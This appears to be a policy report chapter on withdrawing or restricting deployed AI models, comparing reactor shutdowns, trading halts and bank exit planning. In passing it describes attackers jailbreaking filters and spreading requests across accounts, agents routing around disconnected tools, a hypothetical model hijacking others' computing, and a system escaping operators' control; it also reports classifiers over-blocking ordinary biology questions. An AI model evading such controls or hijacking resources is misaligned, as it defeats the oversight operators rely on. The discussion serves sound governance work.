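In a nuclear reactor, sensors compare readings such as power, pressure and temperature with fixed limits. If a reading crosses a limit, the protection system inserts rods that absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction stops within seconds. Nobody has to find the cause or ask the owner about the lost electricity first, because engineers already decided, when they set the limits, which readings justify a shutdown. This is the closest parallel to a trigger fixed in advance for withdrawing a model, but it relies on physical quantities that engineers can measure, and no equivalent measurement exists for misuse of a model.

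The European Union's technical standard RTS 6 requires trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. It cannot reverse completed trades. The American rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit and capital limits, before they reach the market, as the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). An AI provider can likewise refuse new requests and stop those in progress, but it cannot recall answers it has already sent.

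All US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, except in the last 35 minutes of trading. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The market hit the 7% threshold on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. But publishing such thresholds can backfire. China introduced halts at 5% and 7% in January 2016, and within days the market fell past both in under half an hour, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening. If an AI company published exact triggers, attackers could stay just below them, or trip them on purpose to hurt its customers. SB 1047 would have let developers redact parts of the published protocol where public safety required it.

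### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the market. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that switched that function on. A later change had disabled the function's count of shares traded, so it would not stop once it started.

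On 1 August, before the market opened at 9:30, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error in the router. Nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

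Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for halting the router. The SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. EU-style cancellation of unexecuted orders would probably have done little by itself, because orders executed so quickly and the router kept sending more.

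Knight was losing its own money, and it still took 45 minutes to stop. An AI provider would bear only part of the harm from misuse, while a shutdown would immediately reduce its revenue, so without a rule it might hesitate for longer. But rule 15c3-5 had already applied to Knight for a year when it lost the money. Its chief executive had signed the annual certification five months earlier, believing that the firm complied. A law requiring AI providers to have a shutdown capability could fail in the same way unless someone tests that capability.

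### Customers may have no safe state

The most serious objection to these comparisons is that a provider withdrawing a model knows the state of its own servers but little about its customers' systems. Engineers know what state a reactor will be in after an emergency stop, and traders know that a halted market will reopen, usually in 15 minutes. One customer may lose a convenience, while another may be using the model in an emergency service. O'Brien and colleagues concede that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic loss. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same worry about business continuity under the federal bill. The June 2026 order had no end date, so customers couldn't tell whether to wait or rebuild.

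But those safe states exist because people prepared them. Just after a reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off about 6% or 7% of full-power heat, and pumps must carry that heat away. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out their cooling and three cores melted. The power usually stays on after an emergency shutdown because grid operators hold enough reserve to replace a large plant that fails without warning. After Knight's router stopped, the firm still had to deal with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy and another $3.15 billion of shares that it owed and had never meant to sell.

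The objection is therefore stronger against using a switch without fallbacks than against having one. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require backup plans, and the U.S. House of Representatives bill would have officials consider requiring providers to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. When customers have no fallback, cutting off all access at once needs a stronger justification, such as harm that is growing by the hour or is irreversible. Based on the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak involved neither kind of harm.

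A developer can follow even SB 1047's modest instruction to consider critical infrastructure only if it knows which of its customers run any. Often it won't know, because models reach users through clouds, coding assistants and workflow services. A provider that wants to be free to cut off access at once has to identify these customers before an emergency.

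## The case for restricting a model by degrees

A provider that can identify its most dependent customers can suspend some accounts, slow the model down or block certain subjects, and leave the rest of the service running. O'Brien and colleagues want providers to be able to shut a model down quickly, but they treat shutdown as the last of several steps. A provider should use mild measures such as output filters readily and set a much higher threshold for shutdown.

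Simple arithmetic supports restricting a model by degrees. Suppose a report of misuse is true with probability p, the misuse would do harm H, and a full shutdown would prevent all of it at a cost C to customers. Shutdown is worthwhile if pH is greater than C. Now suppose a filter would prevent 80% of the harm at 5% of the cost. The filter is worthwhile if 0.8pH is greater than 0.05C, so the provider can act on a report that is only one-sixteenth as likely to be true as shutdown would require. Once the filter is on, shutdown would prevent only the remaining 20% of the harm, for the remaining 95% of the cost, so the report would have to be nearly five times as likely to be true to justify shutdown as it would without the filter. But if attackers get round the filter so often that it prevents only 20% of the harm, the threshold for shutdown is only 1.2 times as high as without it. The case for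 going step by step therefore depends on how well the early steps work.

### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues sort deployment corrections into five classes. They don't say how long each takes, but the way a hosted model works gives a rough idea.

| Restriction | Threat it suits | Cost to legitimate users | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On users | Misuse by particular accounts or groups | Little, unless the provider blocks the wrong people | Minutes, once the provider knows the accounts |
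| On frequency | Harm that grows with volume, such as mass disinformation | Heavy users and agents slow down or stall | Minutes |
| On capabilities | Dangerous output on particular subjects, such as pathogen design | Harmless requests on those subjects fail too | Minutes for an existing filter, weeks for a new one |
| On uses | Failures in high-stakes work, or harm done through connected tools | Some customers lose the model, and some agents lose their tools | Minutes to disconnect a tool, longer to police a banned use |
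| Shutdown | Danger from the model itself, or from an unknown cause | Everyone loses the model | Minutes on the provider's own servers |

A provider can restrict who uses a model with a blocklist, which bars named users, or an allowlist, which admits only named users. If it draws up an allowlist before an emergency, it can cut off the public and keep serving users such as ambulance dispatchers. A blocklist disrupts other users less, but it only works against misusers whom the provider has already found and who can't simply open another account.

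Frequency limits apply to requests on any subject, so they help when the provider can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The provider can cap prompts per hour, calls to other software, or the number of people or applications using the model. Someone who asks ten questions a day may never notice a cap that stops an agent in the middle of a job. Caps give little protection, however, when a single answer could cause the harm.

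Capability restrictions are the broadest class. Besides filtering output, a provider can stop customers from training the model further, or prevent agents from setting themselves new goals. It can also shorten the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, but this may break customers' software because prompts longer than the new window become invalid. More ambitiously, the provider can retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability. According to the paper, the usual method, training on human feedback, only steers the model away from dangerous answers and leaves the ability in place. Retraining also takes time, and the provider then has to check that it hasn't caused new faults.

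To restrict uses, the provider has to know what its customers do with the model. A ban on high-stakes applications requires checks on who the customers are. Disconnecting the model from web browsing or other tools is easier, since the provider can do it for everyone.

A provider can shut down a model in several ways. The mildest is to take it off the market, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June 2026. A provider can also cut power to the machines running the model, destroy the model, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve.

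### From preparation to recovery

The paper borrows its procedure from cybersecurity. During preparation, a company works out what could go wrong, sets triggers and decides who may act on them. During monitoring, its staff collect test results, user complaints and news reports, and separate real incidents from false alarms and authorised tests. During execution, the company first contains the problem, which may be as simple as disabling one account, and then fixes the underlying cause. During recovery, it tests the fix, ideally with outside help, restores service and investigates why it missed the problem. The paper recommends an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

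In July 2026, OpenAI described going through much of this cycle with a model that only its own staff could use. After seeing unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed, it paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. Pausing was relatively easy because no outside customer depended on the model.

For a model with customers, O'Brien and colleagues assign much of the work on fallbacks to the preparation stage. The provider and its safety-critical customers agree on a fallback, which may be continued access through an allowlist, an earlier model, ordinary software or a person. During an incident, the provider contacts these customers first and helps them switch. A government agency could coordinate this where critical infrastructure is involved. The list of safety-critical customers could be long, since the paper's examples include developers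 of mental health and cybersecurity applications.

The paper acknowledges that customers may build poor backups whatever their contracts require, and that keeping AI out of some decisions, such as whether to launch a nuclear weapon, may be safer than relying on a fallback.

### Keeping approved customers, or cutting them off

Two of the paper's scenarios reach opposite conclusions about approved customers. In the scenario about the raised prompt limit, journalists expose the agents' campaign against a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be stealing trade secrets about American computer chips. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies. It also contacts unapproved safety-critical customers to discuss other systems. Over several months, it identifies the attackers and adds controls,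 then raises the limit again.

The partial measure works because the attacks depended on agents running continuously, which the limit prevents. The approved customers use the model for narrow purposes, so they can reasonably keep their higher allowance.

The second scenario involves the model that gives out instructions for airborne rabies. The weights of a rival's powerful model have leaked, and people use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the first model's filters. The company automatically removes users it catches, but it can't repair the filters fast enough. It considers letting approved customers and its own outside testers keep access. But the leaked model is also good at hacking, so attackers could take over approved accounts and carry on. The company cuts everyone off and moves safety-critical customers first to weaker systems or human operators. It then trains its defences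 against a copy of the leaked model, tests them and restores service.

The two cases are more alike than they look, because the agents in the first scenario were also carrying out cyberattacks and targeted phishing. They might well have broken into an energy company's account and used its higher limit, a possibility O'Brien and colleagues don't discuss. How safely a provider can spare its approved customers seems to depend more on how well they protect their accounts than on the type of misuse. Before approving a customer, a provider could require stronger logins or limit the account to known machines.

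### Sending flagged requests to a less capable model

Fable 5 is partially restricted in routine use. When a request is flagged, a less capable model handles it, so the user loses Fable 5 only for that request. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

The rate was much higher for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because its classifier could not yet separate ordinary questions from dangerous ones. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole release by weeks or months. On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version that reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in its own testing. The company had rewritten the rules that define harmless requests, consulted experts and retrained the classifier.

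Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, now Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic offers life scientists a separate verification programme with looser safeguards, in effect an allowlist. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests but gave no figure for how many it misses, so the 85% measures the relief for users and is little help in judging the remaining danger.

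In Anthropic's own applications, the switch to a less capable model is automatic, and the conversation stays with that model until the user changes back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, API customers have to set up a fallback themselves. If they haven't, a blocked request returns a success code along with a reason for stopping. A program that checks only for error codes could mistake this for a completed request. The classifiers also check files and search results, so an agent can trigger a switch with text that its user never wrote.

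Benchmark results give some idea of the loss in quality. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% for those its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap may not be due only to the change of model. If the overall score is a simple average, the safeguards diverted roughly 15% of the tasks, about three times the launch rate for ordinary sessions. Customers who do demanding technical work are probably diverted more often than the launch rate implies.

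Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, reduced cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% for some users. Its classifiers are still more likely to intervene than those on Opus 5.

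Restrictions on capabilities can also hinder defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the responders had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the requests contained real attack commands. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face used a model on its own machines instead. Hugging Face recommended that providers keep their safeguards and that defenders maintain a vetted model of their own as a fallback. This is sensible advice, but it only helps organisations with the hardware and staff to follow it.

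### Where partial measures fail

A provider must be able to identify a group of users to exclude them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could not exclude only foreign nationals in June. Resellers make identification harder, because the provider may know which company built an application but nothing about the people using it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes that access to the most capable systems should require identity checks, be logged and be revocable, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party. This would make selective withdrawal much easier, but it would also end anonymous access and require providers to hold much more information about their users.

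Partial measures are also poorly suited to cases where the model's ordinary behaviour is the danger. In the antiviral scenario, in which a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, approved customers are as exposed as anyone else. The company also won't bring back earlier models until it has checked them for the same tendency. An older model is the most convenient fallback, but it may well share the fault, since companies often build successive models by similar methods.

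*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) suggests a rule for moving from partial to full measures. If a model proves more capable than its safeguards allow for, the provider should strengthen the safeguards or narrow what the model may do. If losses have already occurred, the provider should halt the model, audit what it did and restart it only after validating the safeguards against its actual abilities. A provider would have to define a loss carefully, or a trivial one could trigger a shutdown.

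Attackers can also evade restrictions by jailbreaking a filter, spreading requests over many accounts to stay under a frequency limit, or spacing out their activity so that nobody connects the events. Agents may get round restrictions without anyone intending it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that if a provider disconnects one tool, the agent's program may retry, use another tool or find a different route. Anthropic tries to make repeated attempts expensive by charging for some blocked requests, including those that its biology classifier stops before any output. Legitimate users whom the classifier stops by mistake also pay.

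Account limits are likely to be useless against a system that has escaped its operators' control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore directs containment at the infrastructure the system needs to run. The system may survive containment as long as it can no longer operate freely, and responders deal with the remaining threat afterwards.

### What developers have promised

Recent work on incident response mostly keeps the graduated approach. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among its proposals. It lists measures for providers that include revoking API access, freezing further training by customers, restoring a safe earlier version and restricting what agents can do. The AI Kill Switch Act would also let officials order a slowdown instead of a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill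 to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office.

Providers have put some of this into practice. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that four vendors offer, in part, documented procedures to slow access, suspend a customer, retire a version and close the whole platform. But much of its evidence concerns ordinary retirement with notice, which reveals little about how a vendor would act in an emergency.

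The leading developers' safety frameworks concentrate on decisions made before release. Perez examined those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none provides for stopping a model already in operation. Google DeepMind would withhold deployment if the risk were unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt further development at its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

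Anthropic's promises have become weaker. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve developers, noted that the policy then in force included removing a deployed model as a last resort, and that xAI said it might temporarily shut a system down completely.

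Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to delaying deployment only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing" development or deployment. Anthropic reasons that a careful developer that stops alone may leave AI development to less careful ones. This is a serious argument against long unilateral pauses, but it applies less to restricting a model for a few hours while staff investigate a jailbreak.

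Perez's verdict on Anthropic needs a small qualification, because the company's policy requires a risk report every three to six months on all publicly deployed models, including a judgement of whether their benefits justify their risks. A report could therefore lead Anthropic to restrict a running model, but is unlikely to do so in an emergency. Anthropic publishes a separate framework under California law, which it says covers its response to safety incidents.

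Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if they do not judge its systemic risks acceptable. Microsoft's general standard for its AI systems, from 2022, requires the company's developers to describe how they would restore an earlier version or turn features off, and how long each change would take to reach every place the system runs. A bank or hospital planning for the loss of a model would need the same information from its supplier.

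## The case for continuity: exit plans and operational resilience in finance

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union make banks plan for the sudden loss of a technology supplier, because they can't guarantee that the supplier will keep operating. They want a bank's most important services to keep running whatever happens to its suppliers. If this approach works for AI, a provider could withdraw a model quickly without doing much damage, because the customers with the most at stake would have something else to use.

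The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, defines operational resilience as the ability to prevent, adapt to, respond to, recover from and learn from operational disruptions. It assumes that some disruptions will happen. A bank remains responsible when a supplier's failure interrupts its service. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a sister company had built, and many customers had trouble using their accounts for weeks. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, partly for managing that supplier badly.

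### From the payment service down to the model

British banks and insurers have had to follow the PRA's method since 31 March 2022. They first draw up a short list of their important business services. Each delivers something specific to identifiable users outside the firm, and its disruption could endanger the firm, an insurer's policyholders or, for the most significant firms, the country's financial stability. The FCA's parallel rules add services whose disruption could cause customers intolerable harm.

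An internal function such as payroll doesn't belong on the list of important services in its own right. But if an important service cannot run without some internal step, the firm has to make that step resilient. The PRA gives the example of a trade that the risk department must clear before anyone can execute it. The clearance is part of the important service, although the risk department as a whole is not. A model inside a bank will usually be like the clearance, an internal step that an important service depends on.

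The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that each service relies on, including those that suppliers provide. It updates the map at least once a year. For a service that uses AI, a useful map would name the exact model and the cloud it runs in, because a provider can withdraw one model and leave the rest running. It would also show whether the fallback depends on the same model. A bank might buy backup fraud software from another company and find, when a model is withdrawn, that the backup relied on it too.

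Next the firm sets an impact tolerance for each service, which is the longest disruption it considers tolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm may add other measures, such as the number of payments affected. One way to set it is to estimate the harm from an outage of a given length, then consider longer outages until the harm becomes too great. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that looks after securities for investment managers judges that its customers would suffer after six hours and that its own soundness would be at risk after eight, so it invests enough to recover within six.

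Firms must ignore the cause and likelihood of a disruption when they set their tolerance for disruption. This makes the method easy to apply to AI. A bank doesn't have to guess whether or why a government would order a model offline, because customers waiting for their payments are affected in the same way by a power cut, an insolvency or a safety withdrawal.

The firm then tests whether it can stay within its tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. *PS6/21*, the PRA's final policy statement, also includes this aim. The test may be a discussion on paper, a simulation or a trial on live systems. Firms can draw scenarios from past incidents, including those in other industries, so since June 2026 it has been hard to call the overnight loss of a leading model implausible. The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to fail, so that managers know their firm's limits.

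Finally, the firm fixes the weaknesses the tests reveal, starting with the services that pose the greatest risk. The deadline for being able to stay within its tolerances was 31 March 2025. The PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model as an excuse for failing, but it accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason, since improvements take time. That is a poor excuse for a bank that chose to put a new AI model into its payment service before it had a way to manage without it.

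### What DORA requires in the plan and the contract

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses to withstand, respond to and recover from technology disruptions, according to *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, a summary on the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. A hosted model that a bank uses every day would almost certainly count as one of the technology services DORA regulates.

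Article 28(8) requires an exit strategy for any such service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for the supplier's failure, a decline in quality, and any material risk to the service's continuous deployment. Exit plans must be comprehensive, documented, "sufficiently tested" and periodically reviewed. The bank must also identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or in-house, and have contingency measures ready.

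The same article requires the bank to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its own business or harming the continuity and quality of its services to clients. Read literally, this is stricter than the British approach, which allows disruption up to the impact tolerance. A bank could meet the literal standard after a sudden withdrawal only if its fallback were already running. But DORA also requires firms to manage suppliers in proportion to the risk, so supervisors may well accept a short interruption.

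Article 30 specifies what the contract must contain. Its second paragraph applies to all technology services and its third adds terms for those that support critical or important functions. Five of the terms would bear on the loss of a model:

- termination rights and minimum notice periods for ending the contract, in Article 30(2)(h)
- help from the supplier during an incident related to its service, free or at a price the parties have agreed beforehand, in Article 30(2)(f)
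- a duty to tell the bank about any development that might materially affect the supplier's ability to serve it, in Article 30(3)(b)
- a duty on the supplier to have contingency plans and test them, in Article 30(3)(c)
- a "mandatory adequate transition period", in Article 30(3)(f), during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the bank moves to another provider or in-house

The duty to report developments could give a bank a few hours' warning. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic talked to officials for hours before the written order arrived. A bank with this term in its contract might have argued that the company should have alerted it during those talks. But a provider may be unsure whether it is free to discuss a government demand, and may hope the talks will succeed.

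### Planned and stressed exits in Britain

British firms follow the PRA's *SS2/21* when they rely on outside suppliers. A revised version, *Outsourcing and third party risk management* (2026), takes effect on 18 March 2027 and keeps the same guidance on exits. The PRA expects a firm to develop, maintain and test a business continuity plan and a documented exit strategy for each material outsourcing arrangement.

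The exit strategy has to distinguish between planned and stressed exits. In a planned exit, the bank leaves its supplier for commercial, performance or strategic reasons and can move at its own pace. A stressed exit follows an emergency, such as the supplier's insolvency. The PRA concentrates on stressed exits and treats them as a last resort, for disruption that the continuity plan cannot manage. The continuity plan might keep a bank running overnight before a stressed exit moves it to a lasting replacement.

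The PRA doesn't prescribe how a firm should make a stressed exit, as long as important services continue. The firm may bring the work in-house, move it to another supplier or find another viable route. Temporary measures are acceptable even if they wouldn't be suitable in the long term. The PRA wants the firm to start planning before it signs the contract, when it can still look for backup suppliers, and to decide which measurements would trigger an exit. Choosing those triggers would have been difficult in June, when a bank that began an expensive move on the third day would have seen Fable 5 return a little over two weeks later.

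Under the revised PRA text, continuity plans should also take account, where relevant, of "political and other risks in the service provider's jurisdiction". A London bank that relied on Fable 5 when the US government restricted it would have faced this kind of risk. If a material supplier has no available substitute, the firm has to find other ways to keep the service within its tolerance.

It is less clear whether a hosted model counts as outsourcing. A firm outsources when a supplier performs work that the firm would otherwise do itself, and the PRA considers whether the work is recurrent or ongoing. Both versions of the statement list "off-the-shelf" machine learning models among the purchases that may fall outside the definition. A model that a bank downloads and runs on its own machines fits that description well. A hosted model that sorts the bank's alerts every day looks more like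 outsourcing, because the bank's staff would otherwise sort them.

The classification probably makes little difference to how carefully a bank must plan. Firms have to assess how material every supplier is, whatever the legal label. Under the current text, controls on a material purchase should be as robust as those on comparable outsourcing. Under the 2027 text, controls should instead suit the risk, but the text lists AI models for trading as an example of a material arrangement. Firms should also, under that text, classify a service as material if they need it on time to stay within an impact tolerance.

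American regulators ask for similar preparation in more general terms. In June 2023 the three main federal banking agencies issued joint guidance covering a bank's relationship with a supplier from planning to termination. It advises banks to consider how they would move an activity to another supplier, bring it in-house or stop it. It doesn't use impact tolerances or require a transition period, and it lacks the legal force of DORA.

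### A fraud team on the evening its model disappears

A hypothetical bank has subsidiaries in London, Dublin and New York. In the evening, simple software flags about 300 suspicious payments an hour. A hosted model from an American provider reads each alert alongside the customer's recent transactions. Each hour, it releases about 270 payments that look harmless and sends the other 30 to fraud analysts. Six analysts are on duty, and each can review ten alerts an hour. A flagged payment waits until the model or an analyst releases it.

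The bank has an impact tolerance of four hours, meaning no customer's payment may be stuck for longer. The tolerance applies to the payment service that customers use, and alert triage is one step in that service.

The provider withdraws the model at 6 pm. If the bank has prepared nothing, all 300 alerts an hour go to analysts who can clear only 60, and the queue grows by 240 an hour. A payment flagged at 7 pm has 240 others ahead of it and waits four hours. Payments flagged after that wait longer, so the bank breaches its tolerance shortly after 11 pm.

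The bank could release every flagged payment without review, but then the fraudulent ones would go through too. The PRA doesn't count a service as within its tolerance if the service continues with insufficient integrity. It also recognises that continuing a service can sometimes do more harm than suspending it, and doesn't want a tolerance to force a firm to act inappropriately. The bank might therefore be right to hold the most suspicious payments for more than four hours, provided it can justify the decision afterwards.

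A prepared bank would have rehearsed for an evening like this. Suppose it plans to call in six more analysts and switch on an older scoring program that it runs itself and that can safely release 60% of alerts. The analysts and the program are both working by 7 pm. The program releases 144 of the 240 waiting payments, leaving 96. From then on, 120 alerts an hour need a person, and the twelve analysts can review exactly that many, so the queue stays at 96 and a flagged payment that needs review waits about 48 minutes. Without the program, the bank would need 30 analysts to keep pace with new alerts.

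| Rule | What the bank prepares | What it has that evening |
|---|---|---|
| PRA's resilience rules | A map that includes the model, a four-hour tolerance and a test of losing the model | The scoring program, the on-call analysts and someone with authority to start both |
| SS2/21 | A stressed exit plan with a possible successor and triggers for leaving | A route to a lasting replacement over the following days or weeks |
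| DORA, Article 28(8) | A tested exit plan, alternatives and contingency measures | Much the same protection, for the Dublin subsidiary |
| DORA, Article 30 | A contract with notice periods, help in an incident and a transition period | A right to the provider's help, but probably no model |
| US joint guidance | A plan to move, bring in-house or stop the activity, in proportion to its risk | Whatever the bank's own risk assessment led it to build |

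The bank already has almost all the tools and staff that are useful that evening. It can probably manage this way overnight, but perhaps not for the nearly three weeks that Fable 5 was unavailable, because the extra analysts have other shifts to work. By the second or third day, it needs another model or more staff.

### When the supplier may not continue

DORA's transition period depends on the supplier being able and allowed to keep providing the service, so it suits an ordinary retirement or a commercial dispute. In June 2026 Anthropic could still run both models, but the export order would have barred it from serving the London and Dublin subsidiaries, regardless of their contracts. The New York subsidiary would have lost the model too, because Anthropic disabled it for everyone.

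A provider that withdraws a model on its own initiative may be legally free to keep serving it, but doing so would prolong the danger. The contract could exempt emergency withdrawals from the transition period, as O'Brien and colleagues' proposal for emergency terms seems to imply, but the bank would then lose that protection when it most needed it. If the danger comes from other people's misuse, the provider could instead keep the bank on an allowlist. Fraud triage is a good candidate because the bank asks the model to do the same narrow task every time.

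If the model itself became unreliable, it might release fraudulent payments with a convincing explanation, and the bank would want to stop using it even if the provider offered to keep supplying it.

Article 30 also leaves a gap, because its minimum notice periods cover termination of the contract, and a provider can withdraw a model without terminating the contract. The bank would still be a customer with access to the provider's other models, but not to the one it had tested, and the provider could argue that it owed no notice. Banks can reduce this risk by naming the model in the contract, so that removing it clearly counts as a failure to provide the agreed service. A large provider may refuse. The PRA asks firms to report any material outsourcing supplier that won't agree to terms the firms need to meet the PRA's expectations.

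### Validating a replacement

A programmer can redirect the alerts to a different model in a few minutes, but the bank doesn't yet know how well that model does the job. Even with identical instructions, it might miss more fraud or hold many more legitimate payments. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee from the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026) notes that the PRA's 2023 principles for managing model risk deliberately included factors relevant to AI. When the PRA and large firms' chief risk officers discussed applying these principles to AI, one topic was independent validation, a check by people who didn't build the model.

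The statistical part of the check can be quick. Suppose the bank tests a new model on 300 known frauds to see whether it misses more than 1% of them in general use. A model with a miss rate of exactly 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If the new model catches them all, the bank can be about 95% confident that the model's miss rate is below 1%.

If one alert in a hundred is a real fraud, 300 frauds correspond to 30,000 alerts. A bank that has kept its old alerts and recorded which were fraudulent can run them through the new model in an evening. A bank without such records would have to collect new alerts, which would take more than four days even if they arrived at the evening rate around the clock. In practice it would take longer, because customers often report fraud some time after it happens. The old alerts, however, may not include the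 latest kinds of fraud.

Independent human review is likely to be the slow part. Reviewers have to examine the test, check which customers' payments the new model holds, and approve the model for use. If the bank has already chosen a fallback, it can do nearly all of this beforehand, and it can send the fallback a small share of live alerts to check that it still works. But providers retire fallback models too, some with only 60 days' notice, and the bank has to repeat this work each time. Until it has validated a replacement, the bank could use the new model only to sort the queue by urgency and have analysts decide whether to release each payment.

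The American rules are less specific on this point. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the three agencies issued jointly on 17 April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance. The OCC, one of the three, says the new guidance doesn't cover generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out, banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to such models, so the New York subsidiary would be unwise to skip validation, though it would have to decide for itself how much is enough.

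### The regulators' likely answer

Regulators would probably reply that the stressed exit exists for these cases. The transition period is one of several protections, and it isn't meant for a supplier that disappears overnight. The PRA expects a firm's outsourcing policy to cover unexpected termination explicitly. DORA requires contingency measures in addition to the contract terms, so a bank that needs its supplier's cooperation to keep operating on the first night has not met either standard.

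This is a good answer for the fraud team, which can return to older software and human analysts. It also removes a possible objection to fast withdrawal, because a bank whose regulator has told it to prepare for a supplier's failure can't easily demand that a dangerous model stay online. But this works only if banks maintain their fallbacks. If the model has handled most alerts for two years, the bank may have cut its fraud team and let the scoring program go out of date, even though the exit plan still lists both. Switching the model off for an hour on a quiet morning would expose this, but a test on paper could easily miss it.

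Some work may have no usable fallback. An agent that reads thousands of pages of loan documents a day may do a job the bank never had staff for. If an important service now depends on that work, the bank would have to keep the service running without that work, accept a long interruption or rely less on the agent. Under the PRA's method, the bank's board has to make that choice before an emergency, because it must approve the tolerances and review the test results.

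Testing for the loss of a model still seems to be at an early stage. In April 2026 Breeden wrote that the Bank was working to add AI scenarios to its operational and cyber testing of the financial sector. An industry taskforce had published two AI scenarios, both about attackers who use AI. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee thought that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, but that the risk would probably grow, possibly fast. If the committee was right, June's withdrawal came before British finance depended much on such models. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that some banks have since been looking for other suppliers.

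Even a sound exit plan could fail if every bank has the same one. If twenty banks rely on one model and name the same rival as their fallback, the rival will receive all their work within an hour of a withdrawal and may not have the computing capacity for it. Article 29 of DORA makes a bank consider whether a supplier is easy to replace, but a bank can't see what the others intend to do. It would help if firms that share a supplier planned their response to its failure together, which the PRA identified as good practice in a 2019 review of insurers.

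Regulators will soon have better information about which firms depend on the same suppliers. Many of the incidents that firms report to the FCA begin at suppliers, according to its *PS26/2* (2026). From 18 March 2027, the PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) will require firms to notify the PRA of all material supplier arrangements and submit a register of them every year. The register will include the most critical links in each supply chain, so it should reveal when a bank depends on a model maker through a software vendor. The British authorities have also begun to oversee four large cloud companies directly, although banks remain responsible for their own contingency planning, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The register will help regulators estimate how many banks would need a new model at once, but regulators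 would have to ask rival providers whether they could serve them all.

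## Direct oversight of critical suppliers, and whether AI developers belong under it

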